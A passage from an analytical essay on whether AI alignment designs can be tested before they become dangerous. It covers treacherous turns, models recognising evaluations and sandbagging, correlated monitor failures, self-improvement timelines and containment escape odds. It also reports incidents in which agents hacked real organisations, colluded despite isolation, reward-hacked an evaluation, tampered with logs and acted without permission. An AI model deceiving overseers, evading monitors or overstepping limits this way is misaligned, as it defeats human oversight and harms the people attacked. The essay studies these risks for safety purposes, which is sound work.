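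Yudkowsky and Soares argue that giving a weak AI a fake opportunity to take over, and training it not to accept, works only on an AI that is "dumb enough to be fooled". An AI that has been told about a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built it and understands in detail what it can do. Researchers could try to read the AI's internal states and create the state it would be in if the opportunity were real, but they would need a theory of how its mind works, and nobody could test that theory on a superintelligence beforehand. The AI's mind might also change as it developed, or it might build successors with quite different minds. Having several superintelligences police one another does not avoid the problem, because that arrangement would also have to work the first time it mattered.

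To show how far good evidence can mislead, they imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery and threaten to destroy it if the delivery fails. Scientists who knew only Newton's mechanics would have an enormous record of successful predictions and a few small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. At the Earth's orbital speed, Newton's assumption that moving clocks keep normal time is wrong by about five parts in a billion. At 90% of the speed of light, a moving clock runs at less than half its normal rate. The scientists' successful predictions would all come from speeds much lower than the delivery requires.

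Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers who have strong theories and understand what they are building sometimes succeed at the first attempt, as some designers of space probes have. They think AI research has no comparable theory or understanding, and conclude that researchers should not push AI as far as it will go and that governments should not let them.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that tests below the harm level can be useful, but doubt that the results will hold above it. Dai's 2013 claim was different because it left builders with no useful test to run. Christiano has made a distinction similar to Yudkowsky and Soares's. He agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first attempt that really counts, but rejects the claim that earlier experiments and failures teach them nothing. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims.

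### How large is the jump?

Every test differs from real use. A carmaker crashes a few cars and sells others, and people trust the results because the differences between the cars are unimportant. Critics of the before-and-after argument therefore ask which difference between weak and strong AIs is supposed to matter, and why.

Good behaviour in a weak system may not predict good behaviour in a strong one, most clearly because the AI itself might detect the difference and respond to it. One defender of this argument compares the AI to a satellite with separate software for testing and for launch, whose engineers may test only the first. Critics see much less reason to expect trouble when the AI becomes able to overpower its builders if it is not working against them at that point, and they want builders to establish this beforehand. Like Christiano, they think the jump in power is so dangerous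 because the AI could be pretending. They have a point, but new power also gives a sincere system new options, which it might handle badly.

Defenders also expect many things to change at about the same time. In one illustration, 24 things differ between the AIs that builders can safely observe and the ones that could kill them. The builders notice smaller precursors of twelve of these differences. They imagine another six and recreate them deliberately, but the remaining six surprise them. Two-thirds of their safety measures still work after these surprises, but the other third fail and everyone dies.

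Whether everyone dies depends on how the measures work together. Suppose six measures each have an independent two-thirds chance of continuing to work. If safety requires all six, the chance of success is about 9%. If any one is enough, as when each is a monitor that can shut the system down, the chance of failure is only about 0.1%. But the 0.1% figure depends heavily on the failures being independent. A system that was pretending to behave well would look for a way past all six monitors at once, and monitors trained on the same human judgements might all miss the same sincere philosophical mistake.

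Another reply is that AIs improve gradually, since developers train a long series of models, each only somewhat more capable than the last. In a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI becomes dangerous during a single 16-hour training run on 200,000 processors. One critic finds it hard to believe that an alignment method would work before such a run and fail completely after it. The critic argues that if methods were becoming less effective, people would see increasingly large failures, perhaps starting with leaks of private data, long before one that could kill everyone. The critic does not promise that developers would respond well, and thinks current methods will need replacing.

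This warning would fail only if a model developed a hidden goal, avoided acting on it in all the smaller ways that might reveal it, and waited, perhaps for a later model to attempt a takeover. The critic thinks this is unlikely. Others think it is plausible enough to worry about. Suppose models above 70 on the ability scale used earlier can reliably hide their aims, a takeover becomes possible at 120, and each model would leave the takeover to a later one. Builders can study deceptive models only below 70, but their methods have to work all the way up to 120. Just below 70, builders catch some deceptive models and miss others. If they catch fewer after adopting a new training method, the method may have made the models more honest or only slightly better at hiding.

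Gradual improvement is less reassuring for a design that is useless while weak, because builders can't check that it still works by using it at each level of ability. Suppose an AI asks people every ethical question until its ability reaches 100 on some scale, and then starts acting on its own prediction of what they would conclude after careful thought. Its ability may have grown smoothly, but its philosophical judgement goes from affecting almost nothing it does to affecting almost everything in one step. Builders could make the change more gradual by letting it decide a few minor cases at 70 and more at 80, but they would learn something from this only if its judgement at those levels were already good enough to be worth testing.

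In 2026, a writer on AI safety argued that every technical plan has to extrapolate beyond its feedback. Experimenters work with AIs that are too weak to pose the full problem. Theorists can think about superintelligence directly, but their picture of the world was formed without observing one. If this is right, Dai can't claim that white-box and normative designs avoid the problem, though he can still claim that a good theory makes the extrapolation safer. The writer recommended making each increase in ability smaller and testing more capable models under conditions people could survive, but this would mostly require less competition between developers.

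### Models that recognise a test

Builders can no longer assume that a system they can contain will be unaware of their tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study of this problem in September 2025. They gave models opportunities for "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and used these as a stand-in for more serious scheming. Training against covert actions made them much rarer but did not eliminate them. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

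But models also took fewer covert actions when they recognised they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. During one experimental training run, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model can seem to behave better only because it recognises more tests. Suppose it breaks the rules in 10% of the tests it does not recognise as tests and in none of the others. If it recognises 2% of tests, its builders measure a violation rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they measure about 7.9%, an apparent improvement of nearly a fifth, though the model would break the rules just as often in real use. If it recognised 95%, they would measure only 0.5%.

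Some readers thought people were making too much of the covert actions, which were rare in most of the tests. In some cases it was unclear what the model was supposed to do. One of the study's authors replied that the team had taken great care to rule out confusion in the tests for deliberate underperformance, and that models still underperformed when their instructions gave them no goal. The author agreed that current models were not consistent schemers, but warned that reducing the measured rate of covert actions to zero would not show that the problem was solved.

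The study is good evidence that models can recognise tests well before they could overpower anyone, but much weaker evidence about long-term pretence. If a design is useless while weak, the AI might learn to recognise tests before it can say anything worth testing about its overseer's considered verdict. Its builders might then never see an honest attempt. This problem does not arise with a sincere system, which would give the same mistaken answer whether or not it recognised the test.

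### When a test does catch a failure

Suppose a developer finds in internal tests that a very capable model goes beyond what it is authorised to do, and cancels the release.

Such a result would count against the idea that a capable system will behave perfectly in every test until it is too late to stop it, because a system that was pretending skilfully and patiently would have stayed within its limits.

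Finding a fault in the model would show that the tests can detect some faults, but not that they detect most of them. If the model had 20 independent faults and the tests had only a 10% chance of finding each one, they would still find at least one about 88% of the time.

The testers in this example also have a fairly clear standard, because someone has set the model's limits and the testers can check a record of its actions for violations. Builders could run the same kind of test on an AI meant to follow its overseer's considered verdict, to see whether it obeyed instructions in the meantime. They could not use this test to check the AI's prediction of the verdict.

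### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI introduced an experiment that imitates the situation of people supervising a superhuman AI. A weak language model plays the part of the people. It labels examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how much of the difference between the two models the stronger one has recovered:

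share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 80%, and the same student would score 90% after training on correct labels, the student has recovered two-thirds of the difference between 60% and 90%. In the original experiments, students generally did better than their teachers but worse than they would have with correct labels. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They hope that a strong model can already do the task and needs only a rough indication of what people want from it.

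Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, set out this hope more formally. They write U(A) for how well an AI performs, including how well its conduct fits human values, and U(H) for how well a human does. Ordinary alignment then means making the difference between them very small:

|U(A) − U(H)| < ε

Here ε is a small positive number. This definition does not suit a superhuman AI, for which human performance is only a minimum. Kim and colleagues therefore compare what a model does with its capacity, meaning the information, knowledge and skills it already has. They argue that training on imperfect labels can close a moderate gap between the two. They also recommend alternating between increasing a model's competence and improving its values.

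Their own experiment gives a reason for caution. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on reading-comprehension questions with varying proportions of wrong labels. The model tended to learn the wrong labels too, except when the labels were close to random, with 40% to 60% of them wrong. Smaller models struggled more with the errors. A more capable student may therefore be better at learning its teacher's mistakes, and a student that does this is failing sincerely. But these errors were artificial, and human errors about ethics probably follow patterns that are harder to recognise as errors.

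These experiments show little about a treacherous turn, because the students had nothing to gain by behaving well and waiting. They are more relevant to Dai's worry about an agent that becomes more capable than its overseer. But the formula requires correct answers. Researchers have those for reading comprehension, but not for the verdict someone would reach after a thousand years of thought.

Builders could use a shorter period of reflection instead. They could train a model on people's quick answers to moral questions, give the same people a week to reconsider, and see whether the model's answers were closer to the later answers than to the quick ones. They could then repeat the test with a day, a month and a year. If the model predicted a steadily smaller share of the changes in people's answers as the period grew longer, they would have good reason to distrust its prediction for a thousand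 years. If the share stayed the same, they would have some evidence in the model's favour, though from periods at least a thousand times shorter than the one that mattered.

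## Could the system do irreversible harm before a test reveals anything?

Dai argued in 2013 that builders might never get a test result, because the system could do irreversible harm before it did any philosophy worth judging. This could happen only if the system became able to do such harm before it became good enough at philosophy. The danger also depends on how quickly it gained these abilities.

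### The danger period

Suppose a faulty system becomes dangerous at 90 on the ability scale used earlier, and tests of its philosophy become informative at 120. Between 90 and 120, the *danger period*, the system could do lasting damage, but its builders could not yet tell whether it was faulty.

An AI meant to act on what its overseer would conclude after a thousand years of thought might, at a capability level of 100, be able to break into a company's computers and rent hardware with stolen money. But if its builders asked it whether insects can suffer, its answers might still be too muddled for them to learn anything about what it would conclude at level 150.

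To do damage during this period, the system would also need a reason to act against its builders' wishes and a way to affect the outside world. It could easily have a reason, since money and computing power help with almost any goal, including one that the AI does not yet understand. Builders have more control over its access to the world. Good containment raises the level of ability at which a faulty system becomes dangerous. If it raises that level from 90 to 130, the danger period disappears.

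AI systems may well become good at hacking before they become good at philosophy. A break-in either works or fails, so developers can let a system practise many times and reward its successes automatically. They have no automatic way to mark its answer to a philosophical question about insects. On the other hand, language models learn a good deal of philosophy from human writing before developers train them to carry out long tasks on a computer.

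### How builders could lose control

Dai worried that a bug in the design or code, together with a large amount of computing power, would let a system improve itself until nobody could control it. Design errors, coding mistakes and rapid self-improvement can also cause problems separately, and the risk from each depends on different assumptions about speed and computing power.

A design error is a mistake in what the builders intended the program to do, even if they wrote it exactly as intended. For example, they might tell an AI to secure enough hardware to run a team of simulated philosophers and forget to limit how much it may take. The AI must already be able to get the hardware, but it doesn't have to be fast. It could spend two years buying data centres legally, and its builders might approve every purchase. It also needs no more computing power at the start than the builders gave it.

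An implementation bug is a difference between the design and what the builders run. For example, a programmer might reverse a sign, so that the system seeks the outcomes it should avoid. Such a mistake could take effect within minutes, but it causes a disaster only if the system is already dangerous. Builders who raise a system's power gradually have a good chance of finding a reversed sign early. This approach protects less against mistakes in the surrounding equipment, such as a misconfigured firewall, because someone can make those on the day of the test.

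A system too weak to do much harm at the start of a test could become dangerous during it by rapidly improving itself. It would have to be good at AI research, able to change its own program or build a successor, and able to make large gains with the computers it had or could seize.

A simple model shows which of these assumptions matters most for speed. Suppose each improvement raises the system's ability by 10%, so that eight improvements slightly more than double it. If the first takes a time T, and each later one takes k times as long as the one before, then:

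time for eight improvements = T × (1 − k⁸) / (1 − k)

If the first improvement takes ten days and each later one is 20% quicker than the last, all eight take about 42 days. If each takes 25% longer than the last, they take about 198 days. If the first takes an hour instead, the totals are about 4 hours and 20 hours. In these examples, the time needed for the first improvement matters much more than whether the process speeds up. That time depends partly on computing power. A system that has to train a large new model at every step would need a huge number of processors and probably weeks, whereas one that improves by rewriting its software might need minutes, at least until it ran out of easy changes.

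### What a transition lasting years would change

Christiano gave a probability of less than 10% to a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid transition from a world like ours to one dominated by superhuman AI. In the discussion of *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, he said he typically imagined a transition lasting at least years, which he still considered very fast. During that time, people could experiment and develop new approaches, and they might become better prepared through brain emulation, human enhancement, better coordination or further work on AI itself.

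Dai replied that he tried not to assume a rapid transition, and that his argument applied even if the transition took years instead of weeks. He doubted that people would coordinate well enough to use the time. They had not achieved nuclear disarmament, which seemed to him a vastly easier problem. He also thought economic theory gave reasons to expect limits on coordination, such as the difficulty of making agents serve the people they act for. Christiano was more hopeful because people had become better at coordinating over history and had built ever larger organisations.

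A slow transition makes an escape through self-improvement much less likely, since a system could not improve itself much during one test. It gives less protection against a design error or a bug in a system that is already dangerous. It could also make the danger period longer. Successive systems would take a week to go from 90 to 120 points if they gained 30 points a week, but three years if they gained ten points a year.

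If developers run a 1% risk of an irreversible accident in each month of those three years, the total risk is about 30%. To keep it at 5%, they would have to cut the monthly risk to about 0.14%. Christiano's hope therefore depends on people using the extra time to make each month safer, or to make their systems better at philosophy before improving their other abilities. He had some reason to expect this, because early accidents in a slow transition would probably be small enough to learn from, and other AIs of nearly equal ability could help contain them.

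### Harm done during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI. According to a Spanish-language summary, UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and 700 of them later took part in the attack.

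Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* mentions two other cases. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK government's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks.

A test can therefore cause the kind of harm it is supposed to help prevent, while also becoming less informative. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that the OpenAI agents had found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then worked for days to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. If they had succeeded, OpenAI would have learned little from the score about the skill it wanted to measure.

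None of these models had a goal defined by someone's long reflection, like the AIs Dai and Christiano discussed, and none caused an irreversible loss of control. The incidents are better evidence about the order in which models gain abilities. They show that models can break into real organisations while people can still stop them and investigate afterwards. A self-evaluating design based on such a model would have some dangerous abilities from the start. Whether it would also be in a danger period depends on how much its builders could already learn from its philosophical answers.

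Some tests found faults before a model reached the public. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, describes OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

Harm can also begin during training, before anyone runs a formal test. A reinforcement learner acts throughout its training, because it learns from the rewards its actions earn. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September, after an internal research model briefly gained limited access to the internet. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*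 acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

OpenAI's response to alarms during training suggests how quickly builders can react. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An hour is short compared with an attack that takes days, but it could be too long if a system improves itself every few minutes. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. That figure isn't directly comparable with Christiano's guess of 1%, which was for the overhead of having an AI consult people, but it suggests that caution can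 take a lot of computing power.

### Safety cases before training

Builders in some industries have to justify a dangerous machine before they run it, using a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. A safety case for a training run might claim that no model will reach the internet during the run. It would support this with evidence for narrower claims, such as that the computers have no outside connection and that staff would notice a new one in time.

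*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to the development of the most advanced models, including their training. OpenAI had already accepted that some models need safeguards during development, and its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires them for systems that reach Critical, its highest level of dangerous ability. One of the framework's criteria for tracking an ability is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

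In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that the argument would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models become complex in new ways at each level of ability.

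The guidelines call for evidence about how the developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes a review in which someone from another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so developers would need a separate argument for using the finished model.

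The kind of argument builders use determines whether they can make a safety case without test results from the system itself. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. Builders can argue that a system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe, that their control measures are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy despite being able to do harm. For much more powerful systems, they might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

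Builders can use results from smaller systems to support a claim that a larger one can't do irreversible harm. In August, OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence about its models' behaviour and its safeguards. But builders must correctly predict that the larger system will stay below the level at which it could do such harm. If their design is useful only at 150 and becomes dangerous at 90, they can't use this argument for the system they ultimately want.

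A claim about control can cover stronger systems because builders can test containment before they build the system it has to contain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the builders can be 95% confident that similar attackers have less than about a 1% chance of success per attempt. But a new model may think of something its predecessors missed, and a long training run offers many opportunities. Even with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a model that made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of escaping. In October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

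Builders need evidence about a system to establish that it is trustworthy. They can gather it during training by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, and testing each one before going further. In November, OpenAI agreed to give outside assessors access to checkpoints. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim they will examine is that training did not give models an incentive to work against their developers.

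Checkpoints don't solve the problem of the danger period. If tests of a design's philosophy become informative only at 120, the builders learn nothing about it from checkpoints at 95, 100 and 110, and have to rely on containment until then. OpenAI also relies heavily on containment during research, because it cannot yet fully rely on its models' alignment to prevent harm. Containment suits a system that only has to answer questions in a sealed environment, but it helps much less with a design that has to gather resources in the outside world before it can do any philosophy.

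A safety case can also leave out a danger because nobody thought of it. Thezvi approved of OpenAI's guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. Thezvi also worried about the habit of listing risks one by one. Dai similarly distrusted theoretical safety arguments because he expected failures he could not describe in advance.

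OpenAI's leaders later went further and proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their argument that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each threshold, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. If the limit stood at 120, builders could not run a design useful only at 150, but they could still be working with a dangerous system whose philosophy they had no way to test.

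OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could also differ greatly in how well they hack and reason about ethics, so builders would need to test those abilities separately to know whether a model was in the danger period.

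## Can anyone tell whether the system's philosophical answers are right?

A sealed system that only answers questions may be safe to test, but its builders still have to grade its answers. If it concludes that insects can suffer, or that a copy of a person has no claim on the original's house, they have to decide whether that counts as a pass. If they can't tell good answers from bad ones, the test is uninformative.

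### What a proof checker can and cannot do

In mathematics, a checker can be much less capable than the system whose work it checks. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program then checks the steps. The program needs no insight into the subject, so it can check proofs that no person could have found.

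In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. Only 127 of the solved problems came with code guaranteeing logical consistency, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some results without a formal proof could contain errors. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a formal proof in Lean, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

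Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of these problems, yet a simple program could confirm about a third of the solutions. So people can sometimes check answers they couldn't find themselves.

Even in mathematics, the checker confirms less than people may assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), but the written proof factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When x is 0, the original expression is 1 and the incorrect factorization gives −1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only Lean's acceptance might conclude that the original argument was sound.

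Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not claim the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

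Philosophers could write arguments in Lean too. Suppose one argues that it is wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons, that shrimps feel pain, and that it is therefore wrong to hurt a shrimp for trivial reasons. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that shrimps feel pain or that "pain" means the same thing in both premises. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can also accept the logic and reject a premise, as many philosophers did with Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. A proof checker would be useful for catching invalid steps, but philosophers mostly disagree about premises and meanings.

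In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics in how debates get settled. A proof can settle a mathematical debate, perhaps after a few rounds of corrections, but there may be no fixed number of rounds that settles every philosophical one. He compares philosophy to a computer that can keep editing its output. If the computer can solve a problem, it eventually stops editing and leaves the right answer, but an observer can't tell whether the current answer is final.

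### Questions with agreed answers

Some philosophical questions have agreed answers. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about decision theory that separates these from questions on which experts disagree. The questions concern situations like Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which always contains $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both.

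Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Players who take only the closed box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while those who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the contents of the box, recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

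A grader can score a model on what each decision theory recommends, but there is no agreed way to score its view of which theory is right. Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that did better on the questions with agreed answers tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. Perhaps better reasoning leads to that theory, or perhaps the more capable models had learned from texts by people who preferred it. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the models tested, which date from 2024, are now far behind the best ones.

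Questions with agreed answers, such as what a philosophical theory implies, can still expose a bad reasoner. A system that can't answer them is unlikely to be a good judge of whether the theory is true. But a high score is weaker evidence of good judgment, since a system can work out what every theory implies and still choose the wrong one.

### Human reasoning held back from training

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested building progressively better models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning that was not in their training data. For instance, researchers could record a group of philosophers discussing a new problem for a month, exclude the record from training, and check whether a model reaches similar conclusions. If the models kept agreeing with each other as they improved, and also agreed with people who had reasoned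 in protected conditions, researchers would become more confident in them. The commenter was optimistic that this would work fairly early on, but admitted that the optimism was not well justified and might be wishful.

Dai replied that researchers could easily miss an error because they didn't know to test for it. The models could fail on entire classes of philosophical problem that nobody has yet realised exist.

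Suppose a model agrees with people on 98% of the test questions, but a tenth of the questions it is later asked belong to a class missing from the test. If it gets all of those wrong, its real success rate is about 88%, while its builders still believe it is 98%. The average may also understate the harm, because a single wrong answer about whether to create billions of simulated minds could matter more than all the right ones.

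Researchers could partly test for this by training a model only on texts written before 1984, when Parfit published the Repugnant Conclusion, and seeing whether it discovers the problem or at least recognises its importance when someone describes it. The problem would be missing from the model's training data, as Dai feared might happen in use. However, there is less text from before 1984, later ideas might leak into the data, and history offers only a limited number of such discoveries. A model that anticipated several of them would deserve more trust than one that only matched recent opinion, though it might still fail on the next unknown class of problem.

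The comparison also treats people's conclusions as the answer key. Suppose those conclusions are right 80% of the time on some set of yes-or-no questions. A system that is always right would score 80%, while one that copies every human mistake would score 100%. Aristotle defended slavery, so a system that perfectly predicted his considered opinions would have produced the same defense. Longer reflection might improve people's conclusions, but collecting them would take longer.

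In the same post, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and being changed by them in ways that affect how one later proposes and evaluates. He thought machine learning might be able to learn evaluation. He expected the other two to be very hard or impossible to learn, because there are few examples of people proposing ideas and because the changes happen inside people's heads. A test in which a model reads two arguments and picks the one philosophers preferred covers only evaluation. Language models can now propose plenty of arguments, so the shortage of examples looks less serious than it did when he wrote. The hidden changes are a stronger reason for concern, because they could lead a model and a person who agree today to hold very different views after a thousand years.

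Dai considered this approach much riskier than the two he preferred. One was to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics and science. The other was to let a group of the best researchers and philosophers think in a safe place with no time pressure.

### Agreement between separate designs

The commenter who proposed building several black-box designs and looking for answers they had in common added the important condition that the designs' errors had to be independent.

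Suppose three designs answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.008 / 0.520, or about 1.5%.

Now suppose each design is still wrong 20% of the time, but half of its errors come from a shared source. On 10% of questions, all the designs fall into the same trap, and on the rest each errs independently about 11% of the time. When three designs agree, the chance that they are wrong is now about 14%. Adding more designs makes the difference even larger:

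| Designs that all agree | Chance they are wrong, independent errors | Chance they are wrong, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1.5% | about 14% |
| 10 | about one in a million | about 27% |

When some questions lead every design to the same wrong answer, agreement among ten designs is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement among three. On other questions, at least one of the ten often makes an independent mistake and breaks the agreement, so the questions that mislead every design make up a larger share of the unanimous cases than they would with three.

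Developers have good reason to expect different models to share errors, because most large language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing and developers adjust many of them using human ratings. If nearly everyone who has written about consciousness made the same mistake, models from different companies would probably repeat it. A white-box algorithm and a brain emulation would have less in common, but neither exists.

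Builders can measure how often two designs make the same errors on questions whose answers are known. If each design gets 200 out of 1,000 questions wrong, both would miss about 40 of the same questions if their errors were independent, and about 111 in the example with a trap. But philosophical questions with known answers may not contain the traps that matter, so a low overlap on them does not guarantee a low overlap on questions whose answers are unknown.

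Disagreement between designs is more informative than agreement. If one design concludes that a simulated brain is conscious and another that it isn't, at least one of them is wrong, and builders know which question to investigate. The commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* would count an answer as agreed if the other models considered it acceptable and not disastrous, even if their own answers differed. This lets builders use answers that are good enough without knowing which is best, but it still fails if all the models overlook the same disaster.

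### Whether a convincing answer is a good one

Dai doubted that overseers knew the answers to many moral questions, so builders may not be able to check a system's answers by asking its overseer. A system more capable than its overseer would also often have to explain why the overseer's first reaction was mistaken. The overseer would then be judging the explanation, and might accept it because it was correct or only because it was persuasive.

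Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current models are in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Debaters still lost after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

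The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. Their impression that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

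This is strong evidence against grading philosophical answers by how convinced people feel. Knowing something about the subject didn't help much either. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among less-informed ones. The participants were members of the public discussing policy, and philosophers with a week to examine a written argument would probably be harder to mislead. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, which builders of a philosophical system would not do. But if those builders trained their system on the overseer's verdicts, it might learn to fool the overseer, as Christiano had warned.

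Builders could make the overseer less vulnerable to persuasion by limiting the length and speed of the system's explanations, though a difficult philosophical argument may need a long explanation. They could also have the overseer wait several months before giving a verdict, when the original conversation would have much less influence. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so an overseer who returns to their original view isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

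### Setting two experts against each other

If a persuasive system can mislead a judge, a second system could be rewarded for exposing its errors. In *debate*, a method proposed in 2018, two systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent.

Researchers first tested this idea partly with people standing in for the AI. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave human debaters a passage and asked judges who hadn't read it to answer difficult questions about it. One debater argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both could reveal short quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time. In a comparison called *consultancy*, which resembles an overseer listening to one AI, a single expert argued for an answer that was right half the time, and judges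 were right 74% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment with AI consultants in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and became less accurate as a result.

Newer experiments on debate have had more mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compared debate with consultancy and with judging an answer alone as ways for a weaker judge to reward a stronger model. The judge sees the problem and the model's answer, plus a critic's position or argument in a debate. The paper describes earlier work in which debate did better than three other methods at a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system became stronger.

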